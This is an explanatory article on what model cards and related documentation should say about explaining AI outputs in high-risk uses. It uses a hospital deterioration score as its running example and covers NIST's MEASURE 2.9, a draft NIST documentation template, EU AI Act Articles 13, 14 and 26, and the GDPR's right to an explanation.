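# Explaining AI outputs in high-risk uses: what a model card must say

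## Model cards, explanations and high-risk uses

A model card is a short document that describes what an AI model is meant to do, how well it did in tests and where it fails. Model cards matter most in high-risk uses, where a wrong output can seriously harm someone's health, safety, livelihood or rights. In these uses, the people who act on the outputs have often never met the people who built the model.

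A nurse opens a patient's record and sees "0.50" beside the name. The number is a model's score for how likely the patient is to deteriorate, meaning get worse in a way that raises the risk of serious harm or death. To use it well, she needs to know whether 0.50 is an even chance or just a point on a scale, what period it covers, and whether the hospital expects her to call a doctor. It would also help to know how often the model has been wrong about similar patients and which readings pushed the number up. A model card can supply some of this, but the rest depends on the ward, and somebody at the hospital has to add it.

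Tănase, Mureșan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use...*, studied a 1,050-bed hospital in western Romania where an AI module has continuously scored adult inpatients and sent alerts to the nursing station since September 2024. They point out that nurses receive the outputs of such systems first and act on them within minutes.

### The nine sections of a model card

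The format comes from a team based mostly at Google. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which they presented at a conference in January 2019, observed that makers of electronic hardware publish each component's performance under different test conditions, while developers of machine learning models had no standard tests and no standard way to report results. They proposed a record of one or two pages with nine sections:

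1. Model details: who developed the model, its date, version, type and licence, and where to send questions.
2. Intended use: the uses and users the developer had in mind, and the uses that are out of scope.
3. Factors: whatever might change performance, such as the group a person belongs to, the instrument that captured the input, or the surroundings.
4. Metrics: the measures of performance and the reasons for choosing them, any decision thresholds, and the uncertainty in the figures.
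5. Evaluation data: the datasets behind the test results, why the developer chose them and how it prepared them.
6. Training data: the same detail where possible, or at least the mix of groups in the data if the data are proprietary.
7. Quantitative analyses: the results, for each factor separately and for factors in combination.
8. Ethical considerations: sensitive data, any bearing on health or safety, foreseeable harms and what the developer did about them.
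9. Caveats and recommendations: gaps in the testing, groups missing from the test data, further advice.

The format spread widely enough that *What's documented in AI?* (2024) covers 32,000 cards. Mitchell and colleagues noted that a card's accuracy depends on its writer's honesty. They doubted that standardisation could soon prevent misleading cards, so they also recommended outside audits.

None of the template's nine sections is for explaining outputs. The paper includes methods for explaining them only as optional extras. A developer can therefore complete the whole template without giving the nurse a reason for the 0.50.

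### Why the results come split by group

An average result can hide a failure that affects one group, and Mitchell and colleagues cite examples from older industries. Crash testers introduced dummies with typical female characteristics only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. Drugs tested only on men led to overdosing in women, and in 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration began to require trial results by age, race and gender. In the best-known case in machine learning, Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and her collaborators later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors for darker-skinned women.

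Splitting results by one characteristic at a time may not be enough. The paper cites a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges saw that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories. But the secretaries were all white, and the Black factory workers were all men. The paper therefore recommends reporting results for combinations of groups. When the team split a smile detector's results by both age and gender, its "smiling" labels were wrong far more often for older men than for any other group.

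Hospital models also need their performance reported by patient group, but vendors do not always do this. Hundreds of hospitals have adopted the Deterioration Index, a proprietary model from the records company Epic, since its release in 2017. According to *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, a study across eight US hospitals, Epic did not report the model's performance by race, ethnicity, age or sex.

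### Models, systems and the people around them

Three other documents sit close to the model card, and people confuse them with it:

- A datasheet describes a dataset: why someone created it, what it contains, how they collected it and what uses they recommend, as Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed.
- A system card describes a whole product; Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, in *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, designed it to show a system's components, how they interact and what data they use.
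- Instructions for use are a legal document, which the EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines as the provider's information to the deployer about, in particular, a system's intended purpose and proper use.

Companies use the terms "model card" and "system card" loosely. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records that "model card" was corrected to "system card", but a few lines later it refers to the "Opus 4.5 model card". A reviewer should judge these documents by their contents rather than their names.

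*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) treats a model as the trained parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) together with the architecture that arranges them, and a system as the model plus everything else in the product, including the interface. Under Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, too, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The boundary can still be hard to find in practice, which makes it hard to settle who has to document what.

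The same model can also be part of quite different systems. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) gives the example of an image classifier that might help flag harmful posts in one product and recommend posts in another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single language model released in two forms with different safeguards. On the ward, the model computes 0.50, but the system also includes the screen that shows the number, the rule that decides when to send an alert and the alert's wording. Accuracy figures for the model alone therefore leave out part of what the nurse deals with.

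The provider is the organisation that develops and supplies a model or system. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work, here the hospital. The nurse is a user who works under the deployer's authority. The patient is an affected person, someone about whom others make a decision using the system's output. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines providers and deployers similarly, but it mentions "affected persons" without defining them.

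A use is high-risk because of the harm a wrong output can do, whatever the technique behind it. A model that ranks patients for urgent review is high-risk even if it is much simpler than a low-risk face detector that finds smiles for a photo album. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* gives examples of systems that assess whether somebody can receive a certain medical treatment, get a job or get a loan to buy an apartment, though EU law defines "high-risk" more narrowly than everyday usage does.

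### What happened, how, and why

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) distinguishes transparency, explainability and interpretability, which people often confuse. Transparency concerns "what happened" in the system, explainability concerns how the system reached a decision, and interpretability concerns why it did so and what the decision means to the user. For the patient with the 0.50 score, a record that the model ran at 02:10 on a given set of readings provides transparency. An account of how the model turns readings into a score provides explainability. The gloss "The score is high mainly because her breathing rate has risen, and here that means a doctor should see her" provides interpretability.

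Many authors use "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably, and some nearly reverse their meanings. Project Vail's *Building a Vocabulary for AI Assurance* uses "explainability" for human-friendly reasons and "interpretability" for what goes on inside the model. A model card should therefore define whichever term it uses. Item MEASURE 2.9 in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) calls for both an explained model and output "interpreted within its context".

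An explanation of a whole model describes which readings it uses across all patients, which count most, and in which direction each one moves the score, while an explanation of one output covers a single patient at a single moment. *Explainable machine learning for real-time deterioration alert prediction to guide pre-emptive treatment* (Brankovic, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that gives clinicians the second kind, a picture of the main factors behind its decision about a patient. Neither kind can replace the other, because blood pressure may matter a great deal across the hospital and have no effect on this patient's score. The provider writes the model card before this patient arrives, so the card can explain the model as a whole, but for single outputs it can only tell readers what kind of explanation the system will show and how far to trust it.

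People in different jobs also need different explanations. Blythe, Naicker and colleagues (2024), in *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, interviewed eight nurses and seven doctors at two Brisbane hospitals about an early-warning tool that turns vital signs into a score from 0 to 8 or more. The doctors found the scale arbitrary and would have preferred the probability of a specific event. The nurses cared more about how they should respond to each score, and one senior nurse doubted that many clinicians think in probabilities. The sample is small and from one city, but the difference fits the two groups' work, since nurses receive the alerts and pass them on, while doctors decide on treatment.

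The tool was also much simpler than a neural network, yet nurses trained to use it complained that nobody at the hospital seemed to understand how it generated its scores. People need to see even a simple calculation laid out before they can understand it.

An auditor cares less about any single patient than about the whole model and its record. She asks which data went into the model, how its error rates differ between groups, and who chose the alert rule and why. The model card's nine sections cover these questions fairly well.

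Model cards serve patients worst. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that affected people would use cards to understand a model or to pursue remedies, but *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) relays a concern that the format suits practitioners and regulators better. A patient or her family will want to know that a model played a part, what it contributed to the decision about her, and whom to ask if the decision looks wrong. The Romanian hospital's procedure covers the first of these. Where it applies, the nurse must record that she told the patient or a proxy that an AI-assisted assessment contributed to the decision. In NIST's terms, this is transparency, but it does not explain how or why the model produced its output.

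### The hospital alert in numbers

Suppose that the nurse's hospital has bought a model that predicts whether a patient will deteriorate within 24 hours. The model gives every patient a score between 0 and 1, and the system sends an alert when the score reaches 0.30. That cut-off is the threshold. A patient at 0.50 is above it, so the nurse gets an alert as well as a number. Before the purchase, the provider tested the alert on 1,000 patients, with these invented results:

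| | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| No alert | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition. Here, 100 of 1,000 deteriorated, or 10%. Sensitivity is the share of those patients that the alert flags, 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of the other patients that the alert correctly does not flag, 810 of 900, or 90%. Some cards give error rates instead. The false negative rate is 100% minus the sensitivity, here 20%, and the false positive rate is 100% minus the specificity, here 10%.

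Sensitivity and specificity both depend on the threshold. If the hospital raises it, the alert will fire less often, so false alarms will tend to fall and missed patients will tend to rise. Lowering it does the reverse. According to *MEWS++*, designers of older warning scores usually set thresholds to catch as many serious events as possible, which causes many false alarms, and staff respond more slowly as the useless alarms pile up. A junior doctor in Brisbane told Blythe and colleagues about night shifts when a patient whose blood pressure normally sits at 95 drops to 89, below the alert threshold of 90, and a nurse has to notify the doctor about someone who feels fine. The opposite failure also occurred when nurses who suspected that a patient was getting worse held back because the score had not crossed the threshold.

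The right threshold depends on how bad a missed patient is compared with a wasted call, so it can't be calculated from the model alone. The best threshold for Epic's index was still unclear years after hospitals began using it. Mitchell and colleagues ask developers to list all the error rates and state which they prioritize and why, so that a hospital with different priorities can see that it needs a different threshold.

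Prevalence, by contrast, depends on the patients and not on the model. It is 10% in this test, but an intensive care unit and a ward for routine surgery will have different figures, so an alert or an output of 0.50 will mean different things for their patients.

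## What NIST MEASURE 2.9 asks and which parts of a model card answer it

The nurse needs information from both the provider and the hospital to interpret her 0.50. NIST covers both in MEASURE 2.9, an item in its AI Risk Management Framework. The framework has four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities, Map establishes the context, Measure covers testing, and Manage covers how an organisation responds to the risks it finds. Each function contains numbered items, and each item describes a result for the organisation to reach.

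Under MEASURE 2.9, the AI model is "explained, validated, and documented", and the system's output is "interpreted within its context", meaning the context the organisation has already identified under Map. NIST says the purpose is to inform "responsible use and governance".

MEASURE 2.9 first covers the model, then the system's output. The provider explains the hospital's model by describing how it turns vital signs into a score, and validates it by gathering evidence that the score works for its intended use, here predicting deterioration within 24 hours. The provider documents the model by writing both down where the hospital can find them. A provider can do most of this without knowing the nurse's ward. Interpreting the output is harder, because its meaning depends on the threshold and on the patients and staff on that ward.

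MEASURE 2.9 gives no further detail on validation, but MEASURE 2.3 calls for tests in conditions similar to those of deployment, and MEASURE 2.5 calls for a record of how far the results generalise beyond the conditions of development. A provider that has tested the alert only in intensive care has not validated it for a surgical ward, however good the figures are.

### What the Map function supplies

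NIST expects most organisations to do Map first and use its results as the basis for Measure. Four Map items relate to how people interpret outputs.

MAP 1.1 covers the system's intended purpose, its setting, the laws and norms that apply there, the kinds of users and their expectations, and the assumptions behind the system. For the hospital alert, the record might state that the system is for adults on general wards, that nurses see the alerts first, and that staff measure each patient's vital signs every four hours. Assumptions like the last one are easy to leave out, but on a ward where staff take readings twice a day, the same model would often be scoring old data.

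MAP 2.2 comes closest to addressing the nurse's questions. It calls for a record of the system's "knowledge limits" and of how people may use and oversee its output. The record should hold enough information to help people make decisions and act on them, so a card that gives only an accuracy figure would fall short.

MAP 3.4 covers whether the people who operate a system are proficient with it, and MAP 3.5 covers human oversight. For each, the organisation should define, assess and document a process. MAP 3.4 might help hospitals like the one in Brisbane where nurses had trained on an early-warning tool but felt that nobody understood its scores.

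A provider cannot finish Map alone. NIST observes that the people in charge of one part of an AI system's lifecycle often cannot see or control the other parts. The alert's developer does not know how many nurses work nights on a given ward, or how long a doctor takes to arrive. The intended-use section of a model card therefore records the context the provider expected, and the hospital has to compare that context with its own.

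### What the Playbook suggests

NIST also publishes a Playbook with suggested actions for each item. *Measure*, the part of the Playbook for this function, lists eleven actions under MEASURE 2.9. These are easier to follow in roughly the order a team would meet them (build, explain, test, document and recheck), though NIST does not intend the framework's actions as a checklist or a fixed sequence.

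NIST advises teams to build models of an inherently interpretable type "when possible or available". Its examples include decision trees, rule-based models and generalised additive models, which add up a separate contribution from each input. It also advises teams to make sure the system can produce post-hoc explanations and audit logs, and to protect the development process against manipulation, including attempts to game the explanations. For instance, someone could adjust a lending model so that its explanations show only acceptable reasons while it still uses a forbidden one.

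NIST suggests combining several methods to explain a model, because a single explanation may not summarise a complex system accurately. A team might draw charts, rank the inputs by how much they affect the score, or train a simple model to imitate the complex one. NIST also wants descriptions to suit the reader's role, knowledge and skill, so one paragraph on explainability is unlikely to serve both a nurse and an auditor.

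A team can test an explanation against the model, checking its fidelity, its consistency, and whether somebody could manipulate it. NIST distinguishes local fidelity, for explanations of one output, from global fidelity, for explanations of the whole model. A team can also test an explanation on people, by asking users and others the system may affect whether it is accurate, clear and understandable. Neither test can replace the other. For example, a nurse can judge whether an explanation is clear, but she can't tell from reading it whether it matches the model's calculation.

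In MEASURE 2.8, the neighbouring item on transparency and accountability, NIST goes a little further. It suggests testing explanations on the people the decisions are about, and checking that the explanations give them a way to challenge consequential decisions. It also suggests tracking how often staff override the system. For a hospital, override rates could be as informative as any test of the explanation, since nurses who dismiss most alerts presumably no longer find them useful.

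On documentation, NIST names model cards as a place for "explanatory and validation information". It lists the model's type, input features, training algorithm, proposed uses, decision thresholds, training and evaluation data, and ethical considerations. It also asks for error rates by demographic group and by any other grouping that matters where the system is used. The nine sections that Mitchell and colleagues proposed cover nearly all of this, but they have no place for the results of the explaining and testing steps. To answer MEASURE 2.9, a card writer should add a section that gives the explanation method, how faithful it proved to be, who tried it, and what they thought of it.

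Finally, the team should test for changes over time, especially in a model that keeps adjusting to new data. NIST asks organisations to decide how often to check that a system is still accurate, unbiased and explainable. Explanations go out of date, as accuracy figures do. If the provider retrains the hospital's model, breathing rate may count for less than before while the card still lists it first, so the explanation section needs a date and a model version.

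NIST sets no pass mark for MEASURE 2.9. Its Playbook gives no minimum fidelity or number of users to consult, and it leaves the organisation to answer the item's first question, which is what level of explainability the system's purpose requires. That makes sense for guidance that covers uses as different as photo albums and intensive care. But a provider that says it follows MEASURE 2.9 has told readers very little unless it also publishes the tests it ran and their results.

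### Four principles for explanations

One of the references that NIST gives for the item helps to make it more definite. In NISTIR 8312, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Phillips, Hahn and colleagues set out what an explainable system should do:

1. Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or its processes.
2. Meaningful: the people for whom the explanation is intended can understand it.
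3. Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how the system works.
4. Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions for which its designers built it, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The first principle sets no standard of quality, so a system could satisfy it with a reason that is wrong or unreadable. The second and third principles rule those out. "Explanation accuracy" is close to what most researchers call fidelity, and it is separate from the accuracy of the model. Suppose a nurse types a breathing rate of 31 instead of 13, the score jumps to 0.50, and the screen shows breathing rate as the main reason. The explanation correctly identifies why the model gave that score, even though the score is wrong for the patient, and it helps the nurse find the mistake.

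The second and third principles can conflict. A full account of a neural network's calculation would be accurate but useless at the bedside, while "high because of her breathing rate" is clear but omits most of the calculation. A card can describe what the short explanation leaves out. For example, if the screen shows only the top three factors, the card could report how much of the score they usually account for.

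MAP 2.2 also covers knowledge limits, but only as something to document. Phillips and colleagues also expect the system to act on those limits by declining to answer when it is outside them. If a patient's blood pressure reading is missing, the system might withhold the score, or it might fill in a typical value and show 0.50 as usual. The nurse needs to know which it does, because a score based on a filled-in value looks the same as one based on complete data. Neither a list of limitations nor an overall accuracy figure would tell her this.

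### A framework under revision

The framework and the Playbook are voluntary, and an organisation may apply all of their items or only some. Both are also changing. According to a notice in the online edition of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 tasked NIST with revising the framework to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. MEASURE 2.9 mentions none of these. The Playbook's advice to report errors by demographic group is closer to diversity, equity and inclusion, though the medical case for reporting them this way does not depend on that topic.

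On December 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment called "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0", where SI stands for "super intelligence". The new name does not appear to restrict the subject to superhuman systems. NIST's *Super intelligence* topic page, created in 2017 and last revised in September 2026, has an illustration with symbols for health, cars and manufacturing. The picture accompanying the draft still shows the four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage.

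NIST plans to update the Playbook only after revising the framework, so the two may not match for a while. A card that refers to MEASURE 2.9 should also name version 1.0 of the framework, in case a later version renumbers or rewords the item.

### A draft template for public documentation

MEASURE 2.9 doesn't specify the layout of a model card, which NIST addresses in a separate project. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), published in July as NIST AI 300-1, proposes one template for documenting datasets and another for models. The templates cover any type of model, from a hospital score to a chatbot, even if the model itself isn't public.

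The publication is a "zero draft", NIST's term for a proposal that it writes and then hands over to standards bodies. NIST asked for comments by September 16, 2026. It plans to revise the text in response and submit it to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in the international subcommittee on AI standards. After that, NIST expects to be one of many participants, so the eventual standard could differ considerably from the draft.

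The template for models has eight main entries, which Amironesei and Dunietz call root fields: identifying descriptors, intended use, usage rights and restrictions, design, training, evaluation, maintenance and monitoring, and governance. Most have a counterpart in the older nine-section card. Maintenance and monitoring is the main addition for a reader of outputs, since the older card has no section for what happens to a model after the card is written.

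Each field carries one of three labels. A card cannot conform to the template without every "required" field. The provider should normally fill in a "recommended" field, but the card still conforms if it is left blank. The provider is free to fill in or omit an "optional" field. Some labels apply only under a stated condition. The scheme is voluntary, so even "required" creates no legal duty and only defines what a provider must do to claim conformity.

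The bare template is very loose, so the paper adds a "default profile", a version with subfields and stricter labels. The table shows the subfields that matter most for interpreting outputs, with invented entries for the hospital alert.

| Field | Label in the default profile | What belongs there | Example for the hospital alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Limitations | Recommended if the provider knows of likely uses for which the model is technically ill suited | Technical constraints and known failures | Scores are unreliable when a vital sign is missing |
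| 2.7 Out-of-Scope Use | Optional | Uses for which the model is unsuitable or inadvisable | Children; deciding who can leave intensive care |
| 4.3 Explainability and Interpretability | Optional | Efforts to make the model's outputs understandable | How each vital sign moves the score |
| 6.3 Quantitative and Qualitative Analyses | Optional | Performance overall and for separate groups | Sensitivity by age, sex and ethnicity |
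| 6.4 Performance Limitations | Recommended if tests revealed limits that users might not notice | Weak results, and when the tests took place | More missed cases among patients on drugs that slow the heart |
| 6.5 Evaluation Metrics and Results | Recommended | Test methods and results for the intended use | Sensitivity 80% and specificity 90% at a threshold of 0.30 |
| 6.5, subfield on robustness | Optional | Performance when the data change or someone attacks the model | Results from a hospital outside the training data |
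| 6.5, subfield on evaluation reliability | Optional | How stable and repeatable the results are | 95% confidence interval for sensitivity: about 71% to 87% |
| 7.1 Monitoring Mechanisms | Recommended | How the model's owner tracks performance and detects drift | Monthly comparison of alerts with outcomes |

Some of these labels are surprisingly weak for a high-risk use. They would make optional both the results by patient group, which researchers found missing for Epic's index, and the confidence interval, which is the range of true values that fit the test reasonably well. The test of the hospital alert included only 100 patients who deteriorated, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be 72% or 86% rather than the measured 80%. A hospital choosing between two products would want to know that. Amironesei and Dunietz themselves say this kind of information lets people judge whether performance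 claims are stable enough to support a decision to deploy.

A card that refers to one of these fields should give the field's name as well as its number, because the numbering in the July text is not settled. It skips from 1.3 to 1.5, and one entry refers to a field 1.7.3 that does not exist.

### How a card can conform and explain nothing

The bare template for models requires only the first field, which identifies the model. A provider could publish little more than a name and a version number and truthfully claim to conform. The default profile adds requirements, including a short description, an identifier for the document and, in many cases, licence terms, but it doesn't require an explanation of the model or any test results. Amironesei and Dunietz are stricter about datasets. If a dataset has at least one intended task, their default profile requires the provider to report how it checked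 that the data were suitable.

A provider can fill in field 4.3 without doing what MEASURE 2.9 calls for. The field is for efforts to ensure that people can understand and interpret the model's outputs and reason about them "counterfactually", which here means working out what the score would have been if, say, the patient's breathing had been normal. It is under Design, next to the model's architecture, which suits a model built to be simple. For a complex model with a post-hoc explanation, the important facts are how faithful the explanation is and whether users understood it, but the profile has no field specifically for these. The provider could report them with the other test results under 6.5 or add its own field, which the draft allows.

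The authors ask for so little because the template has to suit every kind of organisation, model and country, and a requirement that makes sense in a hospital may be a waste of effort elsewhere. They could make the default profile stricter because an organisation that finds it unsuitable can use another. They also point out that detailed documents take time to write and update, can overwhelm non-experts, and may reveal personal data, trade secrets or information that helps attackers.

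These are fair points about a public document, but they matter less between a provider and a hospital, because the provider can share sensitive details in confidence. Amironesei and Dunietz expect public documents to contain less than those for customers, partners and regulators. A hospital that relies on the public card alone may miss material that the provider already has and would share on request.

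The draft lets anyone remedy this by writing a new profile for a particular field of work or level of risk. A profile can make the template's requirements stricter but not weaker. For example, a group of hospitals could write one for clinical prediction models that makes explainability, results by patient group and confidence intervals compulsory. The main fields above them, Design and Evaluation, would then become compulsory too. An organisation that certifies cards could more simply treat every recommended field as required, but field 4.3 would remain optional.

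A provider that claims to conform must say whether it means the bare template or a particular profile. This is the first thing for a reviewer to check, because the bare template guarantees almost nothing about what the card contains.

### What the deployer has to add

A stricter profile for models would still not answer the second half of MEASURE 2.9. Amironesei and Dunietz cover only the model, so the template leaves out the alert rule, its wording and the nurse's screen. The Playbook suggests documenting decision thresholds, but the default profile has no field for them.

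The authors postponed covering whole systems because they consider the practice of documenting them less mature and found little literature on which to base a standard. They also considered including just a few components that often come with a model, such as the filters that check a chatbot's answers, but found no principled way to choose which ones, and invited reviewers to suggest one. It is hard to say where a product such as a hospital alert ends, because it can draw on laboratory systems, patient records and a paging service.

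In the meantime the hospital has to write a supplement, and the Map items are a good guide to its contents. Under MAP 1.1 it would describe the wards and patients that the system covers and how they differ from those in the provider's tests. Under MAP 2.2 it would give the threshold and the reasons for choosing it, the cases in which staff should disregard a score, and the action required for each kind of alert. Under MAP 3.5 it would name the person who checks that the system is working and explain how a nurse can report a score that looks wrong. A provider that sells the whole alert system and knows how its screens and default settings work could supply some of this, but no provider can fill in who answers calls at night. Amironesei and Dunietz expect much of their template to carry over to systems with some adaptation, so the hospital could start from that.

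## What European Union law requires

NIST lets each provider decide how much a hospital needs to know to interpret a score. In the European Union, the AI Act will legally require providers of high-risk systems to supply this information, but not before December 2027. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already entitles some people to an explanation of an automated decision about them. Neither law requires a document called a model card, but a provider with a good one will already have some of the information it needs to comply.

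### Which systems are high-risk

Under Article 6 of the EU AI Act, a system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of what people use it for.

The rule on products covers an AI system that is a product, or a safety component of one, under the EU product laws in Annex I of the Act, but only if those laws require an outside body to assess the product before sale. The hospital alert probably falls under this rule as a medical device, since its scores influence treatment. That could change, because an amendment of July 2026 lets the Commission limit the Act's application where a sector's own law has equivalent requirements for AI. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), by the law firm White & Case, gives medical devices as an example of a sector with such overlaps.

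The rule on uses refers to Annex III, a list of areas that includes biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a report by Hospes, Müller and colleagues for an Austrian ministry, explains that the list covers credit scoring. A provider can claim an exemption for a system that poses no significant risk, such as one that only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider must then document its reasons and register the system. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means automatically evaluating personal aspects such as their health or finances. A bank's system for scoring individuals' credit therefore cannot be exempted.

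In health care, small differences in use can decide whether a system is on the high-risk list. Under the European Commission's draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a public authority's system that checks eligibility for mammograms is high-risk. A system that only identifies people in need of preventive care is not covered by the same entry on the list, though the draft includes a proviso about using its outputs to set priorities. The Commission was due to issue guidance by February 2, 2026, but it was still taking comments on the draft until July 23.

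### Instructions for use, item by item

Article 13 requires providers to design high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The type and degree of transparency must also suit the other duties that the Act places on providers and deployers. The system must come with instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct, clear and understandable to deployers, so a manual could fail by being too long or too short.

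The table lists the minimum contents, with invented entries for the hospital alert.

| Item in Article 13(3) | What the provider must supply | Qualifier | Example for the hospital alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Its identity and contact details | None, except for an authorised representative | The vendor's name and support line |
| (b)(i) | Intended purpose | None | Predicting deterioration within 24 hours in adults on general wards |
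| (b)(ii) | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, both tested and expected, and circumstances that may affect them | None | Sensitivity 80% and specificity 90% at a threshold of 0.30; both may fall if readings are old |
| (b)(iii) | Circumstances of use or foreseeable misuse that may create risks | None | Staff may skip a routine check because the score is low |
| (b)(iv) | The system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output | "Where applicable" | The screen shows the three readings that raised the score most |
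| (b)(v) | Performance for specific people or groups | "When appropriate" | Sensitivity among patients over 80 |
| (b)(vi) | Specifications for input data, or other relevant information about the datasets | "When appropriate" | Vital signs no more than four hours old |
| (b)(vii) | Information for interpreting the output and using it appropriately | "Where applicable" | Whether 0.50 means an even chance, and over what period |
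| (c) | Changes planned at the time of the first conformity assessment | "If any" | Retraining once a year |
| (d) | Human oversight measures, including technical aids to interpretation | None | A button for dismissing an alert and recording why |
| (e) | Hardware needs, expected lifetime and maintenance | None | Software updates every three months |
| (f) | How to collect, store and interpret logs | "Where relevant" | How to retrieve the readings behind a past score |

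Item (b)(ii) requires the provider to state the accuracy it measured, the accuracy that deployers can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that might change it. For the alert, one such circumstance is how often staff take readings.

The Act doesn't define "where applicable" or "when appropriate", and these phrases qualify some of the information the nurse needs most. Item (b)(vii) covers the explanation she needs of what 0.50 means. A provider that omitted it would be taking a considerable risk, because the item probably applies to every high-risk score and the basic duty to make outputs interpretable has no such qualifier. Item (b)(v) leaves more room for argument. A provider might decide that reporting results by ethnic group is inappropriate because its test included too few patients from some groups, but a hospital would want to know about that gap too.

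Item (d) has no qualifier, so the instructions must describe any aids to interpretation that the provider has built into the system, such as the list of readings on the nurse's screen.

### The provider's file and the hospital's duties

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must also prepare technical documentation under Article 11. This file is for regulators and notified bodies, the organisations that assess products before sale. Article 11 does not give deployers access to it. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

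Annex IV lists the contents of the technical documentation, including the system's general logic, what it optimises for, the relevance of its different parameters and the assumptions behind its design. The provider must explain why its performance metrics suit the system, and keep test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed. It must also record accuracy for specific groups. The annex does not qualify this requirement with "when appropriate", although the whole annex applies only "as applicable to the relevant AI system". A provider that leaves group results out of its instructions may therefore still have them on file, and a hospital should ask for them.

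Under Article 14, the provider must deliver the system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and ignore or reverse that output. The form must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system automatically or too much. The provider can build these measures into the product or specify them for the hospital to carry out. For example, it could add a warning when a score is based on old readings, and tell the hospital to train nurses to check the patient before acting on a score.

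Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. A hospital must use the system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. It must monitor the system, make sure any input data it controls are relevant and representative, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think following the instructions creates a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

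Once Article 26 applies, a hospital that scores children will therefore be in breach of it if the instructions exclude them. If only the model card lists children as out of scope, the hospital can treat that as advice.

### Does the Act require explainable models?

Researchers disagree about whether a provider can satisfy Article 13 with good documentation alone when the model is a black box, meaning people can see its inputs and outputs but not how it produces the outputs.

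Several papers find a requirement for explainability in the Act. *Complying with the EU AI Act* (2025), a paper on hand gesture recognition, treats explainability and interpretability as essential parts of transparency for high-risk systems. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) reaches a similar view from the Commission's 2021 proposal. It counts the instructions for use as a form of explainability that the provider supplies before the system runs. It also reads "interpretation tools and methods" in Article 14 as including explainable AI. *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021) also finds explainability in the proposal, but of a kind aimed at achieving and demonstrating compliance.

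Other papers find weaker requirements in the text. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) concludes that the proposal required enough transparency for people to interpret an output, but did not specify what that means technically. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) points out that the Act sets no concrete thresholds and argues that it does not explicitly refer to explainability. The paper still predicts that explainability will become a requirement in practice, because of the GDPR and a proposed directive on AI liability. The Commission has since withdrawn that directive, so the prediction now depends on the GDPR.

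Part of this disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. If instructions for use count, the Act clearly requires an explanation, and a provider can write one without changing the model. It is harder to say whether the system must be able to produce reasons for each output.

The final wording of the AI Act suggests that a high-risk system need not always be able to help explain its output. Lawmakers added items (b)(iv) and (b)(vii) to Article 13(3) after the 2021 proposal, and item (b)(iv) requires a provider to describe this ability only "where applicable". That would be an odd qualifier if every high-risk system had to have the ability. Lawmakers also weakened Article 14, changing the expectation that overseers "fully understand" a system to "properly understand". Neither article requires a provider to choose an inherently interpretable model.

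Documentation alone does not satisfy Article 13 if nurses who have read the instructions still cannot tell what a score of 0.50 means or when to doubt it, however accurate the system is. For some models, the only practical remedy may be to show reasons for each score. A provider that does not show reasons should keep evidence, such as user test results, that deployers can manage without them. A provider that does show reasons could document the method that produces them separately. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes a card for this purpose and matches it to items (b)(iv) and (b)(vii).

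### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

The hospital or bank receives the instructions for use, but the people it makes decisions about may never see them. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives these people their main right to an explanation. It lets a person ask the controller (the organisation that determines why and how to process her data) for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about her.

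The leading case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile operator refused a customer known as CK a €10-a-month phone contract because Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated credit assessment, had found her insufficiently creditworthy. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, citing trade secrets, and lost in 2019.

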